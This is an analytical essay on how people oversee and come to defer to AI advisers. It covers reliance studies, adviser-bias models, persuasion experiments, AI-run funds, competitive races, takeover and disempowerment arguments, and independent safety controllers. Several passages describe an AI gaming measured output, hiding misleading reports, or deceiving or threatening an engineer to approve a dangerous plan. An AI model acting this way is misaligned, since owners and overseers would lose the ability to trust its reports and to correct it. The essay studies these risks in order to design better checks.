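Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists resisted wrong advice from the AI in 86 per cent of cases, but switched to correct advice in only 10 per cent. AI support improved their accuracy by an average of one percentage point. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, so experience protected them from wrong advice partly by making them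 less likely to accept any advice from the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists deferred to a machine much more readily. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

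The run of correct suggestions may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways. If ten good answers can have that effect on a specialist, a year of good cooling decisions could presumably have a larger one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, so they would defer more to its plan for a whole plant than to its reading of a mammogram.

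Asking experts how much they rely on a machine is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may well resist a machine's advice more on moral questions than on what a photograph shows. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI.

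Results from ordinary work are rarer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The physicians who had help do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, though they may have agreed with it anyway, in which case the notes would look the same.

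The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Researchers often make 30 per cent of the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study. Operators of a good system see far fewer errors, so they have less reason to stay alert and less practice at spotting them.

### Air traffic controllers

British air traffic controllers show how experts can learn to use an imperfect tool well. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two operations rooms and spoke with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The controllers use software that warns them when aircraft may come too close. One controller said that at least half the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill was in filtering those out. Another, who thought a tool was right about 90 per cent of the time, knew where to be careful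 with the rest.

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is more or less dependable. Controllers build it up from their own experience and from colleagues on the same watch, a team that shares a shift pattern. They swap tips and discuss why someone chose a particular flight level or shortcut. Different watches come to use the same tools in somewhat different ways.

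*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that controllers learn in training never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. When in doubt, they compare one tool's output with another's and draw on what they know about how the tools work. They treat people in a similar way. They use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with colleagues they know well. With newcomers they are more formal, and rely on knowing that the newcomers have passed the same training and assessment.

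This is close to the selective operator in the table, but Procter and Rouncefield watched and interviewed people and did not count how often a controller was right to ignore a warning. Controllers also have advantages that many operators lack. They can check a predicted conflict against a radar display, and they see warnings throughout a shift, whereas a pilot may wait years for a TCAS alert.

NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, is working with researchers on AI agents that might one day recommend actions to a controller or direct a sector under a controller's supervision. Controllers could learn an agent's weak points only if it made mistakes often enough to notice and kept making them in the same kinds of situation. An update could suddenly change which situations those were. Comparing the agent with other tools would still help, as long as those tools didn't get their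 information from it.

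## Better-informed advisers and persuasion

A company board that doubts an AI's plan for an ammonia plant may have no independent information to check it against, because the design, the cost estimate and the market forecast all came from the AI. An air traffic controller who doubts a warning, by contrast, can look at the radar display. The board can still reject the plan, but if the directors can't tell a good plan from a bad one, the AI largely decides what gets built.

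### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. The theory is about people in organisations, such as a manager who signs off on work that only a subordinate understands, but it fits an AI adviser well.

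Suppose an AI proposes a chemical plant to a board of directors who can't assess the design. Choosing another design at random would be reckless, since most conceivable plants would lose money or hurt someone, so the directors can only accept the AI's proposal or build nothing. They will accept it if they think the AI's aims are close enough to their own. If the board hires experts who can properly assess one plan in five, it gains real authority over those plans, but the AI keeps real authority over the rest, even though the board formally decides on all of them.

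The veto still has some value, because the AI has to propose a plan that looks better than building nothing. This requirement stops visibly bad plans, but not bad plans that look good.

Aghion and Tirole list several things that affect a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgency, reputation and the number of superiors. The ammonia plant's board could face all four. The design has more files than the directors will read. A competitor's plans may leave them little time, and the AI's good record makes reading the files seem unnecessary. On a board of ten, each director may assume that another has studied the hazards.

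They also describe how giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. People put less work into proposals that the boss will probably overrule. An AI system may work just as hard either way, so a board could perhaps check it closely without reducing its initiative.

### Advice from an adviser with different aims

The board could also question the AI, but how much it learns depends on how far the AI's aims differ from the board's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed adviser talking to someone who then makes the decision. The adviser's message has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and the listener can't verify it.

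In the standard example, the best size for the plant is a number s between 0 (no plant) and 1 (the largest plant the site can hold). The adviser knows s, while the board knows only that every value is equally likely. If the board builds a plant of size x, it loses (x − s)² and the adviser loses (x − s − b)². The adviser therefore wants the plant to be larger than the best size by b. The board knows this bias.

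The adviser can't credibly report the exact size. If the board believed such reports, the adviser would add b to the true figure. The board would then learn to subtract b, the adviser would add more, and the board could no longer infer the true figure from the report.

A vaguer report can survive. The adviser might say only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at some size c. On hearing "small", the board builds the average small plant, c/2. On hearing "large", it builds (1 + c)/2. For both reports to be credible, an adviser who knows that the best size is exactly c must not care which one it gives. Its preferred size, c + b, then has to lie halfway between the two plants:

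c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the board builds a plant of size 0.15 or 0.65. If the best size is 0.2, the adviser would prefer 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie and says "small". The adviser could credibly use a third category only if its bias were below 1/12. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the line falls to 0, so the adviser would say "large" whatever the truth and the board would learn nothing from it.

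The general theorem behind this example is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

Without advice, the board's best choice is a plant of size 0.5, which gives an average loss of about 0.083. One word from an adviser with a bias of 0.1 reduces that to 0.031. If the board let the adviser choose the size, the plant would always be 0.1 too large, but the average loss would be only 0.01. Letting the adviser choose gives a smaller average loss than deciding without advice as long as the bias is below about 0.29. So the board has a good reason to give up control if it knows that its adviser's aims differ only slightly from its own.

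### When the board does not know the bias

A board that knows the adviser's bias can always ignore the advice, so on average the advice can't leave it worse off. Advice can leave a board worse off on average if the board believes every report. The table gives the average loss for each kind of board, assuming the adviser can't recommend a plant larger than the site allows.

| Bias | Board that knows the bias | Board that believes every report |
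|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

When the bias is below about a third, the trusting board does better, because it gets a precise answer that is only somewhat wrong. A board that works with slightly biased systems for years could therefore learn, correctly, that it does better by trusting them than by being suspicious. If the next system has very different aims, the same habit could make the board's losses two to four times as large as if it had ignored the advice.

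The owner of a misaligned AI is unlikely to know how it is biased. A real plan also contains thousands of choices. The AI might share the owner's aims on nearly all of them and differ sharply on one, and the board would have no reason to discount the AI's advice on that choice more than on the rest.

The board is better off when it can verify what the AI reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. A board with such an adviser can ask why the plan leaves out a pressure test and treat a missing answer as bad news.

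In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much it helps people to know an adviser's aim by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label stating that the chatbot was an AI, support rose by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, since nearly everyone already knew that. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, support rose by 6.3 points.

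Knowing the chatbot's aim halved its effect on people, and some of the remaining effect may be reasonable, because a biased adviser can still give good arguments. But the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions, so they could reveal its aim by showing people those instructions. The owner of a misaligned AI can't do this, because its instructions describe only what the owner wanted, not the AI's actual aim.

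### When the AI supplies the measurements

A board that can't judge the AI's arguments may prefer to wait for results. This works only if the results reach the board by some route the AI can't influence. If the same system forecasts demand, summarises the sensor readings and drafts the audits, a good quarterly report could mean either that the plant is running well or that the measurements are misleading.

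If one plant in ten has a serious hidden fault, a board that picks a plant at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking a faulty one. If the plant then passes an independent inspection that passes every sound plant and 5 per cent of faulty ones, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the board relies instead on the AI's own reports, and the AI approves every sound plant and half of the faulty ones, a good report cuts the chance only to about 5 per cent. If the AI approves all the faulty plants too, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many reports the board receives. A forecast, a sensor summary and an audit that agree are closer to one piece of evidence than three if the same AI produced them all.

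An AI can learn to mislead people without anyone designing it to. If training rewards it for a factory's measured output, it gets the same reward for raising only the measurement as for improving the factory. Penalising the misleading reports that owners catch may teach it only to avoid getting caught. Christiano doubted that people would see misbehaviour grow steadily worse, because a capable system would learn not to try half-measures that get caught. But he expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem is real, and the model that Anthropic deliberately corrupted provides roughly this kind of evidence.

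People need outside feedback to notice a bad adviser, even on simple questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

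Participants relied heavily on the AI from the first conversations, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In a separate comparison with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The questions were chosen to be hard for people, so engineers would probably resist persuasion better in their own field. But an engineer who approves a new process may get no outside feedback for years, and any feedback before then may come from the AI.

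### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders comes from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, listeners rated a British policy, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

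The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6. When debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

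The AI's lead seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the text was inaccurate.

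In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A change of opinion that fades within months may not matter much to a campaign, but an engineer has to be convinced only until they sign the form, and the plant remains even if they later change their mind.

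Covert persuasion, even over a long period, works much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

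They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to real-world persuasion. This is less reassuring about the workplace, where a company can pay an engineer to read the AI's whole case and answer it.

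### Getting an engineer to approve a dangerous step

Changing someone's mind about a policy is still very different from getting an engineer to approve an unsafe relief valve. The people in these experiments gave up at most £1 and nobody could prove them wrong, while an engineer risks a licence, a career and other people's lives. The engineer can also check the AI's claims outside the conversation, by comparing two pressures on a datasheet and asking a colleague. One bad number is enough to reject the plan, however good the other arguments are.

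A change of opinion also does not reliably lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. We therefore cannot estimate from a 13-point shift in opinion how many engineers would sign.

Investment decisions are somewhat closer to the case of the plant. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance part, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 for the Americans) between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with an AI instructed to promote one fund or read cards that favoured one. Those who talked to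 the AI were more likely to reverse their preference and to stake a small real bonus on their choice.

On both of these measures, an AI with a hidden goal and orders not to deceive anyone did about as well as one told to use manipulative tactics. Removing obvious manipulation might therefore do little to reduce an AI's influence over investors. The results did not fully carry over to other subjects. With food supplements, the AI ordered not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening the views people already held.

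*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a decision much like an investment committee's first review. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. But the written reasons increased agreement without improving decisions, and may have led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

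Questioning the AI directly may not help much either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, now an old model, to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its answer, the model usually defended it with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a wider mix of arguments. Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in. But when a model answers every objection with more material, its answer takes longer to check, and a tired reviewer might stop before finding a wrong figure.

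None of these people approved something that could kill anyone, so the studies don't measure how often an engineer would. Even a low rate might be enough if an AI could approach many engineers. If each of 20 engineers independently had a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe plan, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 64 per cent. This matters only if the owner can keep asking others to sign after the first engineer refuses.

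### Deception and threats

An AI could also get people to cooperate by lying to them or threatening them. Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs and distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's choices.

Deception works well on a project that many people share, because someone who sees only a small part of it, like the contractor with the wrong datasheet, has nothing to report. Withholding information can be enough to deceive people, as it may have been when the shop agent Luna hired its staff. But a lie has to stay consistent with what everyone else on the project can see, so a single engineer who takes a pressure reading may expose it.

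A threat does not depend on trust, but the person threatened knows about it and can report it. Threatening thousands of plant workers would give each of them a reason to call the police. A threat to the one engineer whose signature everyone else relies on would be easier to keep secret, particularly if the AI controlled something that engineer could not bear to lose.

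## Investors, competitors and the cost of refusing

An AI doesn't need to deceive or threaten an owner who already wants to hand decisions over. Owners and investors have ordinary reasons to do so. Software can process more information than a team of analysts, costs less and acts immediately, and a competitor may be about to use it.

### Who approves the trades

For decades, investors have used programs that trade by rules people write. In some newer funds, AI agents also do the research and choose what to buy. These funds differ in who makes the final decision.

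*Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) describes how agents at Poesis, a Californian asset manager, research companies, propose trades and help with timing, while the investment team reviews and approves every trade before it goes through. The fund holds 80 to 100 large American companies and aims to keep each for about three years. It should therefore replace fewer than one holding a week on average, so approval takes little time. In a week-long Poesis test reported in The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, agents ran two strategies with full autonomy and stayed within their mandates, though a week is too short to show how they would behave in a crash.

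At Abundance, a hedge fund started by Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta, AI agents find ideas, pick shares, decide how much to bet and execute trades, and AI alone runs some of the strategies, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. The firm has ten staff and mostly trades its own capital, so the people who gave the AI this authority will bear most of the losses if it does badly.

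Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge-fund firms, uses AI to invest clients' money. The firm discloses in *Risks associated with use of AI Tools* that AI generates the investment logic of one of its strategies, and according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, its AI systems manage billions of dollars. The Wealth Advisor reported that early plans for the fund left people in charge of risk management and a manual "kill switch". Like the operators of Google's cooling systems, they would set limits and watch the AI instead of approving each action.

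Small investors can now delegate trading too. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* reports that several brokerages let customers connect an AI agent that buys and sells on its own. The brokerage Moomoo introduced this in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimated that agents could execute 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of the year. Robinhood keeps AI-managed money in a separate account, which caps what the agent can lose, and notifies the customer of every trade.

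Better returns are not yet a strong reason to delegate. The same article cites a working paper in which AI models recommended narrow, risky portfolios that did no better than passive benchmarks. Mehta said Abundance had beaten several indexes but declined to name them. Labour savings are easier to see, since Poesis reportedly thinks it could manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees.

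Share purchases are also safer to delegate than factory construction because they are easier to reverse. An owner who dislikes what the agent bought can usually sell it the same day, perhaps at a loss, but nobody can sell a half-built ammonia plant that quickly.

### Knight Capital

Losses can still build up faster than the people watching can stop them. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in ordinary, non-AI software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened.

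Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the eighth server the switch turned it back on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not tested the function again.

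When the market opened, the server kept sending orders because it could not detect when to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short a net $3.15 billion of shares in others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff had chances to catch the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, lagged under the volume of trades and could not block orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which triggered the old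 function on those servers too.

Knight's staff had every reason to stop the trading and nobody told them not to, but they ran out of time because they were looking for the cause while the program kept trading. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure would have worked even if nobody understood the fault, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. Approval by a person suits a fund that replaces a holding every week or two, but it could not have worked for a program making about 1,500 trades a second.

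### A race between two firms

Knight could have afforded to have a second technician check the servers. Checks are harder to defend when a competitor skips them and grows faster as a result.

Suppose two firms of equal size carry out an AI's plans, and each plan adds 3 per cent to output. The fast firm completes a plan every four weeks. The careful firm takes six, because it checks each plan first. After 52 weeks their output has grown by factors of

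fast: 1.03^(52/4) ≈ 1.47

careful: 1.03^(52/6) ≈ 1.29.

The fast firm has grown by 47 per cent and the careful one by 29 per cent, counting progress on an unfinished plan, so the careful firm is now 12 per cent smaller. If a firm's value is proportional to its output, checking pays only if it averts expected losses of more than about 12 per cent of the fast firm's value.

The threshold for checking a single plan is lower than that might suggest. If a bad plan would destroy the firm and a check would always catch it, checking is worthwhile when more than about one plan in 100 is that bad. If the check catches only half of the bad plans, the threshold rises to about one in 70.

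Even when checking is the better choice, investors may not see it. If 100 fast firms each run a 15 per cent risk of ruin every year, which is above the threshold, about 44 are left after five years, each nearly twice the size of a careful firm. The careful firms have still done better on average, because none of them has failed. But an investor who compares only the firms still in business will see that those that skipped the checks are larger.

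A careful firm also has to survive long enough to be proved right. If its customers or lenders leave for the larger rival in the second year, an accident at that rival in the fourth year comes too late to help it.

The model leaves out anything that rewards caution during the year, such as customers who pay more for reliability. It also assumes that checking always takes two extra weeks. If it took one extra week, the careful firm would finish the year only about 7 per cent behind.

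### Liability, insurance and a common rule

Suppose both firms start the year worth $100 million. Checking costs a firm about $18 million in lost growth. Suppose skipping the checks creates a 2 per cent chance, over the year, of an accident that does $2 billion of damage, mostly to other people. The expected damage is $40 million, but the fast firm can't lose more than the $147 million it is worth by then, so its expected loss is only about $3 million.

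Compulsory insurance changes the calculation if the cover is large enough. The table is based on the assumptions that a check prevents the accident, that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and that insurers know who checks.

| Arrangement | Average cost to the firm of skipping the checks | Better choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability up to the firm's own value | $3 million | Skip |
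| The same, plus $500 million of insurance | $13 million | Skip |
| Insurance for the full $2 billion | $40 million | Check |

The firm would start checking once the required insurance cover reached about $740 million. A smaller policy would compensate some victims without changing how the firm behaves.

If a common rule instead requires both firms to check, both finish the year worth $129 million and neither falls behind. Each gives up some growth, but a firm that wanted to be careful no longer risks losing its customers by checking. The rule also works when nobody can put a price on the accident.

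Knight's case shows how a common rule can fail. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market, and most of it had applied for about a year when Knight's program went wrong. More than a year after the loss, the SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, with a penalty of $12 million. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the program malfunctioned. A common rule doesn't slow a fast firm much if the firm can satisfy it by listing the controls it already has.

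British regulators said in a joint statement in October 2026 that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, so the owner can't blame the agent. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the statement.

No single firm can check for some losses, because an agent that sells when prices fall may be sensible on its own but dangerous when a thousand others do the same. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and raised the possibility of switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She also said that having a person in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the danger of agents reacting to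 similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### How control could pass without anyone deciding to trust

A rule shared by competitors applies only inside the borders of whoever enforces it. Several writers on AI risk therefore think that competition could lead firms and countries to leave most decisions to AI, even if nobody decides that the AI deserves to make them.

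In a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure", the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software to help managers, then find that it can do most of the managing. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade with each other in materials, construction, electricity and manufacturing, until as a group they need nothing from other companies. Their owners get rich. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, no one can stop them, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much for everyday needs.

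Critch mainly argued that removing any one company changes very little, because another takes over its role. Likewise, if the careful firm in the race refuses, its customers will buy from the fast one.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, the need disappears and people's influence weakens. These losses reinforce each other, since companies with most of the wealth can shape the laws that might have restrained them. This could happen even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked, and none lied, seized anything or had a secret plan.

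*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes competitive pressure on governments. The United States and China each fear what the other will do if they hold back, so both set up special economic zones where AI systems build a robot economy without the usual permits. In the version that ends in catastrophe, trust influences officials as well as competition, because they come to believe that the AI is on their side.

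*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most concrete version of the argument about countries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American data on what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He found that physical output could double roughly every year. At that rate, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, they would move to a neighboring state, and that if every large country agreed to a ban, some smaller country would still be tempted to allow them.

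His calculation assumes AI that can do any work people do at a competitive cost, and he doesn't think today's systems are close to that. The inference that someone would say yes because it would be very profitable is also a political judgement, which the industrial data can't settle. But the argument is hard to dismiss because it requires only one country to agree.

### The case for slow adoption

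In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted a much slower change. They argued that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products on it and organisations have rearranged their work around those products, which took decades with electricity in factories. They expected safety-critical work to change most slowly. One of their examples was a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also thought competition often encourages companies to keep control of their AI, because a company usually has to pay for some of its AI's expensive mistakes.

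The philosopher Adam Bales questions a later step in the argument, that powerful AI would leave people powerless. An AI fund that makes a fortune gains the power to do many things, but that alone takes nothing from anyone else. His *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) lists ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, though not all of them have to be true. One is that some systems will have goals large and long-lasting enough to need nearly unlimited resources. Another is that people will voluntarily give them substantial power.

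Bales also points out that an AI would have reason to control people only within a certain range of ability. A weak system could not control them, and a very strong one might neither need human labour nor fear human resistance. Even within that range, an AI would have reason to use force only if it worked better than trade. A system that needs plant workers might do better to pay them, since coercion could provoke them to shut it down. Bales considers the arguments for the strongest claims speculative and the question unsettled. His paper covers only AI systems that actively seize power, so it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument about a slow loss of human influence.

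### Adoption in 2026

British finance is a fair test because it has money, competition and a lot of software. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of firms' use of AI. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent, about two firms, had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent were using, or planned to use, agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

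Capabilities have advanced much faster than that. Breeden said in her June speech that the length of the software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that the pace might have increased since. Firms have had capable agents for some time but, like American utilities, mostly use them for advice. Narayanan and Kapoor look right on this point so far.

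The survey is less reassuring about how carefully firms check the systems they use. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts for the most important systems they bought from outside.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants thought the caution of firms' own risk departments might hold up deployment. Several also said that the usual way of approving a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. Some proposed more testing and monitoring of outcomes instead. That is a reasonable response to systems nobody can fully explain, and the people in Christiano's story began to judge their factories the same way.

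Adoption has been fastest where people risk their own money and don't need anyone's permission, as at Abundance and among Moomoo's customers. That fits the competition argument better, although the amounts are small compared with those at the large banks.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the cost of caution depends on how much the AI's plans are worth. If each plan in the race added 0.3 per cent instead of 3, the careful firm would finish the year only about 1 per cent behind. If the fast firm doubled in a year, as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could, a rival that took 50 per cent longer over each plan would finish 21 per cent behind. Firms that are cautious in 2026 are mostly giving up small gains, so their caution is weak evidence of what they would do if refusing cost them a fifth of their value every year.

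### Refusing a plan that looks dangerous

Competition explains fairly well why a firm would stop checking routine decisions, because each check takes time that a rival is saving. It is a much weaker explanation for why a firm would carry out a plan that its own staff could see was dangerous.

In the race, rejecting one plan sets the fast firm back four weeks, or about 3 per cent of its output, and the firm can return to full speed with the next plan. If the owner believes the plan has more than a 3 per cent chance of destroying the firm, rejecting it is the better choice, whether or not the firm has a rival.

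An owner might still go ahead if the danger fell mostly on other people, as with the $2 billion accident, or if refusing looked even worse. A company that expects a 30 per cent chance of bankruptcy without the plan could rationally accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster with it. Few companies are that desperate over a single plan, but governments that fear losing a war might be, which is why Christiano's factories keep running after people have begun to worry about them. An agreement to refuse together would remove that fear as a reason to go ahead, provided each government could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

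For most owners, the greater danger is not realizing that there is something to refuse. The owner of the ammonia plant would be unlikely to approve a relief valve they knew was wrong, even if a competitor was building faster. But if they had already cut the engineer's review from two weeks to two days to keep up, they might approve the same valve without knowing it was wrong.

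## Checking a plan before acting on it

An owner who wants to catch a bad relief valve before signing needs an independent check, meaning a test of the AI's plan that doesn't depend on the AI's own account of it. The owner then has to trust a gauge, a simulator or a list of assumptions instead of the AI, which is an improvement only if those are easier to get right.

### A safety controller for one tank

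The simplest check approves or blocks one command at a time. Suppose an AI controls the pumps that fill a tank, and the liquid must never rise above 10 metres. A small separate program reads the level every five minutes and either permits filling until the next reading or closes the inlet valve. At full power the pumps raise the level by 0.2 metres a minute, or 1 metre between readings, so the program permits filling only when the level is at or below 9 metres.

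If the level is at 9 metres or less, it can't pass 10 metres before the next reading. If it is above 9 metres, the program closes the valve and the level stops rising. So a tank that starts below the 10-metre limit stays below it, whatever the AI commands. This argument doesn't depend on the AI's aims, intelligence or past results, and an engineer can read the whole program in a minute.

The argument does depend on the pumps, the valve and the gauge. If the valve takes a minute to close and the gauge can read 0.1 metres too low, the safe threshold drops to

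10 − 0.2 × (5 + 1) − 0.1 = 8.7 metres.

If a contractor later fits pumps that raise the level by 0.3 metres a minute and nobody updates the program, the liquid could reach 10.6 metres. If the gauge stuck at 8 metres, the rule would fail completely, because the program would keep allowing the tank to be filled.

Engineers can catch some of these faults with a runtime monitor, which compares measurements with the tank model's predictions. If the level rises faster than 0.2 metres a minute, or doesn't rise at all while the pumps are running, something in the model is wrong and a cautious backup controller takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of mathematical safety methods, describes a related design for more complicated equipment. An advanced controller runs the plant. Before each step, the system checks only that the backup could still bring the plant back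 to safety afterwards, so nobody has to show that the advanced controller's choices are good, or even understand them.

The backup for a tank only has to close a valve. A chemical reactor may stay hot for hours after operators cut the heating, and most of the work is designing a backup that can always return it to a safe state.

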